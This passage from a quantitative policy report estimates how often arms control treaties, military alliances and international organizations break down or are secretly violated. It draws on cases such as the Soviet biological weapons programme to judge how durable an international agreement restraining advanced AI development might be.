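Leaving expiries out of the count of failures makes fixed-term treaties look safer than they probably are. Five of the agreements (the first London treaty, SALT I, START I, New START and the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty) had fixed terms and lasted until they expired or a new treaty replaced them, for a combined 49 years without a breakdown. A government that tires of a fixed-term treaty can wait for it to expire, but it has to withdraw from a permanent one. Counting only withdrawals would therefore record the same loss of interest as a failure for permanent treaties but not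 for fixed-term ones.

Which failure rate to use for an AI agreement depends on the agreement's design. A five-year pause like the one in the Plan A scenario is supposed to expire, so the rate for breakdowns alone is a reasonable fit. But the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose is open-ended, and if it had to be renewed every five or ten years, a missed renewal would be as bad as a withdrawal.

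### Two members or many

Agreements between two states broke down more than twice as often per year as agreements with several members:

| Members | Breakdowns | Years | Yearly rate | 95% interval | Rate with expiries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 3 | 144 | 2.1% | 0.4% to 6.1% | 4.2% |
| Several or many | 4 | 431 | 0.9% | 0.3% to 2.4% | 1.2% |

The difference could plausibly be real. Lippert compares an agreement between adversaries to a contract, which a government can sensibly leave if its rival cheats. Leaving a worldwide ban is a poor response to cheating. A government that abandoned the Chemical Weapons Convention because another member had kept some nerve gas would gain little and weaken a rule that protects it from everyone else.

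We can't confirm this explanation from these numbers. If both groups had the same underlying breakdown rate, at least three of the seven breakdowns would fall among the two-member agreements by chance about one time in four. The gap could also have arisen because the worldwide treaties mostly banned things that nobody was doing.

### Giving up weapons or giving up options

Five of the twenty agreements mainly closed off options that their members weren't using: the Antarctic, Outer Space and Seabed treaties, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention. No government had military bases on the ocean floor when the Seabed Treaty took effect, for example, so members gave up very little by keeping it. Fourteen agreements limited weapons that at least some members already had or tests they were already carrying out. The Washington treaty, for example, made navies scrap battleships.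 Open Skies fits neither group because it allowed surveillance flights and didn't limit any weapons.

| What members gave up | Breakdowns | Years | Yearly rate | 95% interval | Rate with expiries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing weapons or tests | 6 | 272 | 2.2% | 0.8% to 4.8% | 3.7% |
| Unused options | 0 | 285 | 0% | up to 1.1% | 0% |

For the unused options, the upper limit comes from the rule of three. Adding one imaginary failure, as Sevilla and Erdil recommend, gives a best guess of 1/285, or 0.35% a year. At that rate, an agreement has a 90% chance of lasting 30 years. Agreements on existing weapons or tests have a 52% chance of lasting that long, or 33% if expiries count as failures.

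This distinction also seems to explain most of the gap in breakdown rates between two-member agreements and larger ones. Among agreements that limited existing weapons or tests, those with two members had three breakdowns in 144 years (2.1% a year), and those with more members had three in 128 years (2.3% a year). The larger agreements look safer overall because they include all five bans on unused options. If what matters is how much members give up, adding more countries to an AI agreement might do little to protect it.

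Some of the classifications are debatable. The Biological Weapons Convention is in the unused group because the United States had already renounced the weapons, but other members had not necessarily lost interest in them. The two test-ban treaties restricted testing but did not restrict the weapons, and the Partial Test Ban let governments move their tests underground. Removing both treaties from the group of existing weapons and tests would leave six breakdowns in 173 years and raise the group's yearly rate from 2.2% to 3.5%.

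The Chemical Weapons Convention, also in this group, has stood for 29 years, even though it required the United States and Russia to destroy the world's two largest stockpiles. So an agreement can last even when it requires states to give up weapons they already own, though chemical weapons probably had less military value than battleships or missiles.

An AI agreement made today would fall somewhere between the groups. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so in one sense it is an unused option. But companies in the United States and China are spending heavily on research that could lead to one, and the seabed treaty is a poor comparison for an agreement that would have to stop work already under way.

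### When one rivalry ends several treaties

The intervals so far are calculated as if the breakdowns were independent, which they clearly weren't. The Washington treaty and the limits in the first London treaty lapsed on the same day, 31 December 1936. Germany renounced its naval agreement with Britain in April 1939, and the war that began in September ended the second London treaty. The later breakdowns are also connected. The United States left the INF Treaty and Open Skies within 16 months of each other, under the same president, and both times accused Russia of breaking the rules. Lippert's European list has the same pattern, with seven of its ten failures between 1935 and 1941 and the other three all involving Russia's conflict with Ukraine or the West.

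Splitting the twenty agreements by period shows how uneven the risk has been:

| Period | Breakdowns | Years of exposure | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1923–1939 | 3 | 25 | 12% |
| 1961–2001 | 0 | 288 | 0% (upper limit 1.0%) |
| 2002–2026 | 4 | 262 | 1.5% |

A forecaster in 2001 who dismissed the interwar naval treaties as too old to matter would have had a record of 288 years without a breakdown. Adding one imaginary failure would have given a rate of 0.35% a year, and so a forecast of about one breakdown in the 262 further years that the agreements accumulated by 2026. There were four, and the chance of four or more at that rate is only 1.4%. Including the naval treaties would have given a rate of 3/313, or about 1% a year, and a forecast of two or three breakdowns, which would have made four unremarkable. The naval treaties make up only 4% of the exposure, but in 2001 they were the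 only evidence of what happens to arms control when relations between great powers collapse.

A rough way to allow for dependence is to count episodes. The seven breakdowns can be grouped into three:

- the collapse of naval limits before the Second World War (three treaties)
- the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty (one)
- the falling-out between Russia and the West (the CFE, INF and Open Skies treaties)

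Seven treaties ended in three episodes, an average of 7/3 per episode. The 95% limits for three events are 0.62 and 8.77. Multiplying these limits by 7/3 and dividing by 575 years gives a yearly rate between 0.25% and 3.6%. The central estimate is still 1.2%, but the chance of lasting 30 years could be from 93% to 34%.

The successes are not independent either. The eight standing agreements have lasted a combined 413 years, but all within the same 65 calendar years, when the great powers did not fight each other directly. If a war between great powers would end most of these agreements, they have been exposed to that danger for 65 years, not 413. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of 4.6% a year for the risk of such a war. The second London treaty is the only agreement in the table that was in force when such a war began, and it did not survive.

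### How much twenty agreements can settle

Because so few agreements have failed, the estimated breakdown rate depends almost as much on which agreements are counted as on how they fared. One could reasonably add Lippert's three oldest survivors, on Spitsbergen, the Åland Islands and the Turkish Straits, which have lasted about 300 years in total. That would lower the rate from 1.2% to 0.8% a year. Adding instead two deals that weren't formal treaties, the 1994 freeze on North Korea's nuclear programme and the 2015 agreement with Iran, would raise it to 1.5%, because they lasted only about 11 years in total before collapsing.

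The definition of an ending has a similar effect. Open Skies still exists among its remaining members, and the CFE Treaty has never formally ended. Counting both as still in force would leave five breakdowns in 600 years, or 0.8% a year. That would be legally defensible, but it would ignore the departure of the countries whose forces the treaties mainly covered.

None of these choices brings the rate for the whole table close to 10% a year. If the true rate had been that high, 575 years would have produced about 57 breakdowns, and even heavy clustering could hardly reduce that to seven. Arms control agreements therefore do not always collapse within a few years, although two of the four naval treaties did break down within four years.

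It is harder to say whether agreements on weapons that states already have could be safe enough for a long AI restraint. They would need a yearly failure rate of 0.35% or less to have a 90% chance of lasting 30 years, but their estimated rate is 2.2%. If their six breakdowns came from three separate episodes, the lower limit of that estimate is about 0.5%, which is still too high. But the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty angered Russia and could count as the start of the later falling-out. That would leave two episodes and reduce the lower limit to about 0.3%, just below the required 0.35%.

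## How often agreements are broken while still in force

A treaty can stay in force and keep all its members for years after one of them starts violating it. Most of the counts so far miss such cases because they record when an agreement ends or a state leaves. For example, the Biological Weapons Convention appears among the twenty arms control agreements as 51 years old and still in force, although the Soviet Union secretly violated it for more than fifteen years. A secret violation of an AI agreement could be worse than an open withdrawal, because the other governments would still be complying.

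### From breaches per test to breaches per year

Researchers who study broken promises usually count breaches per test, where a test is an occasion on which keeping the promise costs something. For a military alliance, the test is an attack on one of the partners. An alliance signed in 1900 and first tested in 1914 therefore provides one observation, however quiet the 14 years before it were. To get a yearly rate from such data, one also needs to know how often tests come:

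yearly violation rate = tests per year × chance of breach per test

Suppose an alliance faces a war that triggers its terms once every 25 years on average, and partners break their promises in 25% of such wars. The yearly violation rate is 0.04 × 0.25, or 1%, and the alliance has a 95% chance of getting through five years without a violation. If it faced such a war every year, it would still be "reliable 75% of the time", but the yearly rate would be 25% and the five-year chance would fall to 24%.

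A test is harder to define for a restraint regime, because a member could start a forbidden project on any day but on most days has no particular reason to. The Mine Ban Treaty, for example, faced few serious tests before Russia invaded Ukraine. An AI agreement might face a test whenever a rumour spreads about a rival's secret project or a technical advance makes such a project easier to hide. If algorithms keep improving, the second kind of test would probably become more frequent.

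### How often allies keep their promises in war

Alliances in wartime are the best-measured case. Storm (2023), in *Measuring alliance reliability*, a report for Norway's defence research establishment, reviews the main statistical studies. Sabrosky, and separately Siverson and King, made the first estimates in 1980. Leeds, Long and Mitchell revised them in 2000, and Berkemeier and Fuhrmann later extended the period to 2003. The newest estimate is from Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025), in *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*

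| Study | Period | Share of tested alliances that members honoured |
|---|---|---|
| Siverson and King | 1815–1965 | 23% |
| Sabrosky | 1816–1965 | 27% |
| Leeds, Long and Mitchell | 1816–1944 | 74.5% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, all pacts | 1816–2003 | 50% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, defence pacts | 1816–2003 | 41% |
| Chiba, Johnson and Leeds | about 200 years | about two-thirds |

The jump from 27% to 74.5% comes mostly from a change in the coding rules. The early studies recorded whether a state joined its ally's war, while Leeds, Long and Mitchell recorded whether it did what the treaty required, which is often less. Some alliances promise only neutrality, and many apply only to a particular enemy or region. The American commitment in the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization covered only communist aggression, so India's attack on Pakistan in 1971 did not trigger it. A state that stayed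 out of such a war broke no promise, but under the older rules it counted as an unreliable ally.

Berkemeier and Fuhrmann used nearly the same rules as Leeds, Long and Mitchell, so the fall from 74.5% to 50% is mainly due to the years after 1945. Storm reports that their dataset has 59 tests before 1945 and 43 from then on, and that members honoured their promises in only about 14% of the later tests, or six. A 41% success rate over all 102 tests means 42 honoured promises, so members must have honoured 36 in the 59 earlier tests, or 61%.

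That sounds like a collapse in reliability, but the yearly rate tells a different story. Storm counts 104 defence alliances that were active at some time between 1816 and 1944, and 178 between 1945 and 2003. The studies don't give their total exposure. If the earlier alliances were in force for 10 years each on average and the later ones for 20, which seems plausible given how many of the later ones were still standing in 2003, the conversion gives:

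| Period | Alliance-years | Tests per year | Chance of breach per test | Yearly violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1816–1944 | 1,040 | 5.7% | 39% | 2.2% |
| 1945–2003 | 3,560 | 1.2% | 86% | 1.0% |

The chance that an alliance would be broken when a war triggered it more than doubled, but the yearly violation rate fell by half because such wars had become much rarer. The fall depends on the assumed durations, and with equal durations in the two periods the yearly rates would be almost the same. In either case, alliances did not become more likely to suffer a wartime violation in a given year. Both yearly rates are below the 2.7% for two-country alliances that ended in violation, which also counts promises broken in peacetime.

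### How much depends on the coding

The 14% figure is fragile because the 43 tests after 1945 came from only 20 wars. The Arab League accounts for seven of the 37 violations, since each war involving one of its members triggered the same treaty again, and the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956 accounts for another three. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds also find that alliances were less reliable after 1945, especially those with many members, but they attribute the low figure for these larger alliances to a few closely related cases.

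Alliances with many members are also more likely to count as violated, because one member's breach is enough. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann count the treaty between Australia, New Zealand and the United States as violated in the Korean War because their source did not list New Zealand as a participant. A later version of that source does list it, so the treaty would now count as honored. If an alliance has 20 members and each independently has a 95% chance of sending troops, the chance that all of them do is 36%. An AI agreement with many members would have the same problem if a breach by one member counted as a violation of the whole agreement.

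Storm's main case is the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958, when China shelled islands held by the Nationalist government on Taiwan. The United States sent the Nationalists artillery and air-to-air missiles, escorted their supply boats and made plans for nuclear strikes. China declared a ceasefire after six weeks. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann still count the alliance as violated, because under their rules a state participates in a war only if it contributes at least 1,000 troops or loses at least 100 people in battle. The treaty required each side only to "act to meet the common danger" and did not specify how. By the same rules, the United States broke its promise in all five tests that Storm identifies between 1945 and 2003.

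Such rules are probably too strict for predicting whether an ally will get useful help. They may suit an AI agreement better, because a government that kept nine-tenths of its promises but let one laboratory carry on in secret might still cause the disaster the agreement was meant to prevent. But a data centre that slightly exceeded a computing limit by mistake would also be in breach, and a count that weighted both events equally would be of little use.

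Berkemeier and Fuhrmann found that members honoured 50% of all pacts but only 41% of defence pacts, so they must have kept other promises, such as staying neutral, more often. This is modestly encouraging for an AI agreement, which also requires governments to refrain from something. But most states stay out of most wars anyway, whereas a government that refrains from building a powerful AI may be giving up something it badly wants.

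### Which allies break their promises

Leeds (2003), in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, examined what distinguished the 25% of promises that states broke between 1816 and 1944. She expected violations to follow changes since the signing, as in her later work with Savun, and to come from states that lose little by breaking a promise. The data fit both explanations. A change in a member's power, or in how it makes policy, strongly predicted a violation. Major powers and non-democracies were more likely to break their promises.

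The finding about major powers matters more here, because an AI agreement needs them. Leeds argues that a major power suffers less from a reputation for breaking its word, presumably because smaller states need its help whatever they think of it. Nieman and Gibler, two political scientists, dispute the finding about democracies. They argue that democracies look reliable because they are concentrated in peaceful regions, where they are rarely called on to keep their promises. After accounting for the dangers around each state, they find that democracies are no more reliable than other states. If they are right, a government's record of keeping promises may mostly reflect how rarely those promises were tested.

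### Do attackers pick the weak alliances?

Storm objects that the wartime studies examine only alliances that failed to prevent a war. An alliance that deters every attacker never enters the data, although it has done what its members wanted. Only 19% of the defence alliances active between 1945 and 2003 faced a test, compared with 53% in the earlier period. NATO is missing because its members have invoked their mutual defence clause only once, after the terrorist attacks of September 2001, and the dataset excludes attacks by non-state groups.

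The idea is older than Storm's report. Stephen Long's *A Winning Proposition?* traces it to a 1995 model by Alastair Smith, in which an aggressor chooses targets whose allies look unlikely to fight. An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose there are 800 solid alliances, whose members would honour 95% of their promises, and 200 shaky ones, whose members would honour 30%. The average alliance is 82% reliable. If aggressors challenge 2% of the solid alliances and 40% of the shaky ones, they test 16 solid alliances and 80 shaky ones, and members honour their promises in about 39 of the 96 tests. The measured reliability is 41%, half the true average.

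Real aggressors may not be so selective, and no one knows how much of the measured unreliability comes from selection. But selection distorts the yearly rate much less. That rate divides all violations by all alliance-years, including those of alliances that nobody dared to attack, so a low rate of tests offsets a high rate of breach per test. Selection becomes a problem when a forecaster combines the chance of breach per test from alliances with a different frequency of tests. If an AI agreement faces a serious test every five years, a 39% chance of breach per test gives a violation rate of 7.8% a year, while the 5% chance for the solid alliances in the example gives 1%.

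It is unclear which of those is the better guide. One cause of the bias is absent, because no outside aggressor chooses when to test a restraint agreement. Another may remain. A government is more tempted to cheat when it suspects that its rival is cheating, so the shakiest agreements may face the most tests here too.

### A violation that stayed hidden

Everybody can see when a state abandons an ally in a war, but governments hide weapons programmes, and the Soviet biological programme shows how long they can keep one hidden. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969. At about the same time, the Soviet government decided to build a large programme based on new biotechnology, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas 2016).

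The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and set up an organization called Biopreparat the next year. The Federation of American Scientists' profile *Biopreparat* describes it as a civilian drug and vaccine company that provided cover for weapons work at some forty facilities. About half the staff developed weapons and the other half worked on cures. The Soviet Union was therefore in violation from the day the convention took effect in 1975.

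The convention had no inspectors. An anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk in 1979 made Western governments suspicious, and the United States accused the Soviet Union of cheating, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The first detailed account came from Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist who defected to Britain in October 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged the programme in 1992 and ordered an end to it. Someone listing proven violations would have had none to record until 14 years into the convention if they knew what Pasechnik had told the British, or 17 years if they waited for an official admission.

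Even the end date of the Soviet violation is uncertain. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, which summarizes a book by Milton Leitenberg and Zilinskas, reports their view that Russia may still keep parts of an offensive programme. Outsiders don't know what has happened inside three military laboratories. The book also describes a late-1960s American deception campaign that falsely implied the United States had a secret biological programme. The campaign may have strengthened a Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped, and so encouraged the Soviet violation, much as a real American breach might have.

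The Soviet programme changes an estimate from the arms control record. The five agreements that mainly banned unused options had no breakdowns in 285 agreement-years, and adding one imaginary failure gave a best guess of 0.35% a year. If the Soviet programme counts as a failure in 1975, the convention contributes one failure and no failure-free years, which leaves one failure in 234 agreement-years. Adding the same imaginary failure raises the best guess to 2/234, or 0.85% a year, and lowers the chance of an agreement lasting 30 years from 90% to 77%. The other four agreements could also have hidden violations, which would make the true rate higher still.

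### What governments report about each other

Official compliance reports are the nearest thing to a yearly record of violations. The United States has published its judgements for decades, and *Russian Arms Control Compliance* (Ford, 2020) reviews 35 years of them. These reports are useful because the government checks for breaches every year, not only after a war or a defection. But the United States is itself a party to many of the agreements it assesses. The U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) assesses American compliance first, then that of other states, beginning with Russia's under New START.

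New START shows how hard it can be to turn such a report into data. In January 2025 the U.S. Department of State (2025) reported that it could not give Russia's total number of long-range nuclear weapons, because Russia had stopped supplying the data and notifications that the treaty required. This open violation left the United States without one of its main ways of checking whether Russia was keeping to the limits on weapons. A researcher could accurately record either one clear violation or no proven violation of the treaty's central limit.

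A finding of compliance can also be weak evidence of an agreement's strength. In its 2020 report, the American government found that New START was the only arms control treaty Russia was complying with, according to The Washington Times (2020). A senior official said Russia complied because the treaty did not get in the way of its nuclear build-up. If so, Russia's restraint had rarely been tested, and its compliance gave little reason to expect it to accept a limit that would interfere with its plans.

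Now that New START has expired, neither side can violate it. *Nuclear disarmament, arms control, non-proliferation and security*, a review of 2025 by the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, reported that negotiations on a framework including China, Russia and the United States looked unlikely at the end of that year. Future reports may well list fewer violations simply because there are fewer limits left to break.

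### Correcting for violations nobody has found yet

A simple model shows how much hidden violations can distort a rate. Suppose members begin to violate agreements at a constant rate v, and outsiders discover each violation at a constant rate f once it has begun. The share of agreements that members have broken after t years is

B(t) = 1 − e^(−vt)

A violation that began in year s is known by year t with probability 1 − e^(−f(t−s)). Averaging this over all possible starting times gives the share of agreements with a known violation:

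K(t) = 1 − (f × e^(−vt) − v × e^(−ft)) / (f − v)

With v at 2% a year and f at 10%, members have broken 33% of agreements after 20 years, but outsiders know about only 20%. The remaining 13% look sound. A researcher who divides the known violations by the years of apparent compliance will get too low a rate, both because some failures are missing and because the years between a violation and its discovery count as successful ones. The table shows the result for groups of agreements that all began at the same time:

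| Years since the agreements began | Broken | Known to be broken | Yearly rate estimated from known cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 2% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 18% | 7% | 0.7% |
| 20 | 33% | 20% | 1.1% |
| 50 | 63% | 54% | 1.5% |

The true rate is 2% in every row. The estimate is about a fifth of that after five years and about half after 20 years. It rises as old violations come to light, so agreements can seem to be becoming more likely to fail when nothing about them has changed. The error is largest for young agreements, for which a government most wants an early warning.

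The correction is easy if the discovery rate is known, but that rate is hard to measure. Averages based on known cases leave out violations that nobody ever finds, so they probably make discovery look faster than it is. The Soviet case is compatible with the 10% rate used here, since about 23% of violations would then stay hidden for more than 14 and a half years, but a single case is also compatible with many other rates. After 20 years, members would have broken 33% of agreements, but only 13% would have a known violation at a discovery rate of 5%, compared with 28% at a rate of 30%.

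For an AI agreement, how long a violation goes undiscovered also affects how much harm it does. Suppose a secret project needs three years to build a forbidden system, and other governments can stop it if they find it sooner. At a discovery rate of 10% a year, the project has a 74% chance of finishing unnoticed. If there is a 2% chance each year that a government starts such a project, the chance of starting one that produces a finished system is about 1.5% a year. With better inspections that find a project after one year on average, only 5% of projects would finish, and the yearly chance would fall to 0.1%. For the agreement to have a 90% chance of lasting 30 years, the yearly chance would have to be about 0.35%, which would require inspectors to find a project within about 20 months on average. The Soviet programme ran for more than eight times that long before Pasechnik defected.

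## Which failures the historical record misses

The historical record misses other failures besides hidden violations. Some agreements are missing from the lists, and others continue to exist on paper after their members have stopped acting on them. Most of these gaps make the historical failure rate look too low.

### Agreements that failed before anyone made a list

Suppose governments make 100 agreements in the same year, and 3% of those still in force fail each year. Nobody keeps a list until year 20, when a researcher catalogues the surviving agreements. By then about 54 remain (100 × 0.97^20). Over the next ten years the researcher sees about 14 of them fail. The 46 that failed earlier never enter the catalogue, a gap called *left truncation*.

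Because the researcher knows when each surviving agreement began, it is tempting to count exposure from that date:

- years before the catalogue: 54.4 × 20 = 1,088
- years after the catalogue: 476
- yearly rate: 14.3 / 1,564 = 0.9%

The calculation should exclude the 1,088 earlier years. An agreement that failed during them could not have entered the catalogue, so they could only appear as years of success. Dividing the 14.3 failures by the 476 later years gives the true rate of 3%. Including the earlier years raises the apparent chance of lasting 30 years from 40% to 76%.

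The error grows with the delay before cataloguing. With the same ten years of observation, a catalogue made in year 5 would give an estimated failure rate of 1.9% a year, and one made in year 40 would give 0.5%. Counting only from the catalogue date fixes the calculation, but it can't show how often agreements fail in their first 20 years, even if new agreements are especially fragile.

Existing lists could miss a short-lived agreement in several ways. Many scholars take their list of international organizations from the Correlates of War project, an academic collection of data on conflict and diplomacy. According to *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Gray 2018), that list defines an organization as having more than two members, regular meetings and a secretariat or headquarters. A body that collapsed before it opened an office might therefore never qualify.

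Gray also describes a dataset that records organizations at only three dates, so it misses any that were founded and failed between two of them. If two dates are 20 years apart and organizations fail at 3% a year, about a quarter of those founded in between will have failed before the second date. At 10% a year, more than half will have failed. The United Nations registers a treaty only after it has entered into force, so its register omits agreements that governments signed but abandoned before then.

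Comparing the number of early endings with the number expected from the average rate gives a rough check on whether a list is missing many early failures. The 561 organizations in the record that begins in 1815 all had at least ten years in which to end. At that record's average rate of 1.1% a year, about 57 would have ended within ten years of their founding, and 47 did. The difference of ten could be due to chance or to a few missing short-lived bodies. For the true rate to be twice the recorded one, the list would have to omit about 240 organizations that lasted five years each, more than the 218 endings it contains, so left truncation is probably a minor problem in this record.

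Missing failures could be a serious problem for the twenty arms control agreements, which are on the list because they are well known. Adding eight forgotten agreements that each collapsed after three years would raise their breakdown rate from 1.2% to 2.5% a year. The list could also be missing successes, which would make the rate too high, because people remember Germany renouncing its naval agreement with Britain better than they remember a dull agreement that two countries quietly kept.

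### Organizations that survive on paper

The Arab Maghreb Union, an economic organization in North Africa, went 18 years without a full meeting before its members met again in 2012. The Correlates of War data record it as existing throughout. *Life, Death, Inertia, Change*, a 2020 essay, notes that these data measure only whether an organization exists and which states belong to it.

A dataset can also omit an ending entirely. The Organization of Central American States folded after 1973 and re-emerged under another name in 1993. Gray found that one dataset lists it as a single organization that existed continuously from 1951 to 1992. That dataset therefore misses one failure and counts as survival nearly two decades in which the organization did not operate.

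Gray measured how common this is among 70 international economic organizations between 1948 and 2013. For each year, she checked the Yearbook of International Organizations for evidence that an organization was active, mainly whether it held meetings. She then compared trade among its members with the prediction of a *gravity model*, which estimates trade between two countries from the size of their economies, the distance between them and features such as a shared language or border. She counted an organization as alive if it met at least once that year and its members traded at least as much as predicted. She called it a "zombie" if it was active but its members traded less than predicted, and dead if the Yearbook omitted it or listed it as inactive.

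Across all organizations and years, organizations were alive in about 52% of observations, zombies in 38% and dead in 10%. A dataset that records only whether an organization exists would count 90% of the years as survival. Dividing deaths by only the years in which organizations were fully functioning would raise the death rate by a factor of 1.7.

That still doesn't count becoming a zombie as a failure. Suppose every organization starts out functioning, stops at a constant rate z and never recovers. If researchers follow each one for 19 years, the average lifespan in Gray's data, the share of years in which it functions is

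(1 − e^(−19z)) / (19z)

Setting this equal to 52% gives z = 7.8% a year, about seven times the 1.1% rate at which international organizations formally end.

The 7.8% is probably too high to use as a failure rate. Some zombies recover, as the Arab Maghreb Union did in Gray's coding. Others do useful work outside their original purpose, such as the Economic Community of West African States, which made little progress on trade but developed what many regard as Africa's most effective peacekeeping system. The trade test is also harsh. It uses a gravity model fitted to average trade, so many groups of countries would fall below its prediction even if every organization worked well. However, Gray's ratings agree closely with those from three other studies of economic organizations, so they are unlikely to be just a product of her method.

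An AI inspectorate would need a test closer to its purpose, such as how many data centres it inspected each year and whether members acted on its findings. In a later policy brief for the United Nations University, Gray recommends comparing an organization's meetings and activities with their past level. This comparison would identify an inspectorate whose visits had fallen from 200 a year to 20, even if its office was still open.

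### Agreements that never took effect

Lists of treaties in force also leave out the agreements that governments discussed but failed to conclude. In *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements*, Kreps compiled a dataset of all arms control agreements proposed since 1945, with any dates of signature and entry into force. Budlong (2021) counts 48 agreements in *The Institutional Design of Arms Control*, a master's thesis based on that dataset. Of these, 29 entered into force (60%, with a 95% interval of about 46% to 73%).

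Budlong drops the other 19 when measuring how long agreements last, since an agreement that never began has no lifetime. This is right for a yearly failure rate, but somebody asking today whether an AI agreement will be standing in 30 years needs both numbers:

chance of standing in 30 years = chance of taking effect × chance of then lasting 30 years

Budlong puts the chance that an agreement takes effect at 60%. If it does, a breakdown rate of 1.2% a year gives it a 69% chance of lasting 30 years, so the overall chance that it is standing after 30 years is about 42%. A constant failure rate of 2.9% a year gives the same result at 30 years but is misleading for shorter periods. It implies an 86% chance that the agreement is standing after five years, when the correct figure is 57%, because most of the early risk is that the agreement never takes effect. Once an agreement is in force, only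 the 1.2% rate applies.

The 60% is uncertain because it depends on what counts as a proposal. Most ideas for arms control never get far enough for a researcher to list them, and counting them would lower the share. But governments can also fail at one negotiation and succeed at the next. *Improving the Efficacy of Arms Control* (Nelson, 2013) covers just over 40 successful and unsuccessful negotiations between 1945 and 2010. The Cold War talks on cutting conventional forces in Europe ended without an agreement, but later talks produced the CFE Treaty. At Reykjavik in 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev discussed eliminating all nuclear weapons but failed to agree because Reagan would not give up his missile defence programme. Some observers credit that meeting with preparing the way for the INF Treaty a year later.

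Counting only treaties in force also leaves out some partial successes. The United States never ratified SALT II, the 1979 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, but Presidents Carter and Reagan agreed to stay within its limits. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty has never taken effect either, though it led to a worldwide system for detecting nuclear explosions.

The proposals that failed were probably the ones governments found hardest to accept. If they had entered into force, they might have broken down sooner than the 29 agreements that did enter into force. Governments might likewise accept an AI agreement they would normally reject, only because a frightening accident has just happened. That agreement could lose support as the fear fades, so a failure rate estimated from agreements adopted in calmer conditions would be too low for it.

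### Promises that were easy to keep

In the early 1990s several scholars, including Abram and Antonia Chayes, argued that states generally comply with treaties for reasons that have little to do with enforcement. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996) that states comply because most treaties require little of them. The paper compares this to a school orchestra that makes no more mistakes than before, despite losing most of its rehearsals, because it has switched to easier music.

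They define a treaty's *depth* as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Their model has two countries that each start with a tariff of 100%. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each gains more in the short run by keeping its tariff high while the other cuts. To prevent this, each threatens to raise its tariffs again if the other cheats. In their example, a threat to retaliate for two periods can sustain a tariff cut of 5%. Even a threat to retaliate forever can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%, because deeper cuts increase the temptation to cheat faster than they increase the treaty's benefits.

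Arms control fits this argument fairly well. SALT I froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the United States had none under construction and the Soviet Union could finish those it was building. SALT II would have let the number of nuclear weapons rise by 50% to 70%. Downs and colleagues describe the Washington Naval Treaty as the most ambitious arms control agreement ever made and the one with the most compliance problems. Two American aircraft carriers weighed nearly 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000, and one Japanese cruiser was 20% larger than Japan had announced.

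The INF, CFE and START treaties are harder for Downs and colleagues' argument to explain, since they required deep cuts without strong enforcement. START I cut the warheads it covered by about 40%. Downs and colleagues suggest that these treaties may have required less change than they seemed to, because the Soviet political system was collapsing and might not have kept the weapons anyway. That is plausible, but it makes the theory difficult to test, because nobody can observe how many missiles Moscow would have kept without a treaty.

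Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, studied a case where countries' behaviour before signing is visible. Countries that accept Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) treaty agree not to restrict payments to foreigners for everyday transactions such as imports. In data covering up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, signatories had restrictions in 26% of the yearly observations, compared with 76% for countries that hadn't signed. But among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions had already fallen from 70% to 31% over roughly the last four years before signing. The IMF encouraged countries to sign once they had removed most of their restrictions, so signatories were partly selected for already complying.

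An earlier study by Beth Simmons found that signing made restrictions up to 27 percentage points less likely. Von Stein used a statistical model that allows for unmeasured causes of both signing and complying, such as a government's commitment to free markets, which reduced this figure to 13 points. She concluded that the legal promise had little effect of its own.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, argue that a treaty can both attract states willing to comply and help to keep them compliant. A government that lifts its restrictions because it plans to sign is arguably already responding to the treaty. They also dispute von Stein's statistics, having rerun the model assuming no selection bias and found an effect of 16 points, compared with 13 when they allowed for it. Most of the fall from 27 to 13 therefore came from other modelling choices,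 such as how to account for the time since a country's last restrictions.

Simmons and Hopkins then matched signatories with similar countries that hadn't signed, including ones with the same record of restrictions over the previous four years. They found good matches for 42 to 47 of 66 signings. In the year after signing, the signatories were 24 percentage points less likely to have restrictions, with a 95% interval of 4 to 43 points. That interval includes von Stein's estimate of 13, so the size of the effect remains uncertain. Matching also can't rule out unmeasured differences between the two groups.

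Both sides agree that states tend to sign treaties they expect to keep. This alone biases a historical failure rate, because however much the treaties improved compliance, the rate describes states that were mostly willing to comply already. An agreement that demands a large sacrifice from reluctant states should fail more often than average.

As a rough guide, arms control agreements that limited existing weapons or tests broke down nearly twice as often as the twenty agreements as a whole, and governments had chosen to accept even those limits. Gray's data on economic organizations give weaker evidence of the same pattern. In her fullest model, each step towards closer planned integration, such as from a free-trade area to a customs union, nearly doubles the odds that an organization is dead rather than alive, but two simpler models show no clear effect.

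This kind of selection may also explain a puzzling result in Budlong's thesis, that agreements without verification tended to last longer. Governments have little reason to demand inspections when nobody gains much by cheating. If selection explains the result, verification is more common in difficult agreements but doesn't cause them to fail, and removing inspectors from an AI agreement would not make it last longer.

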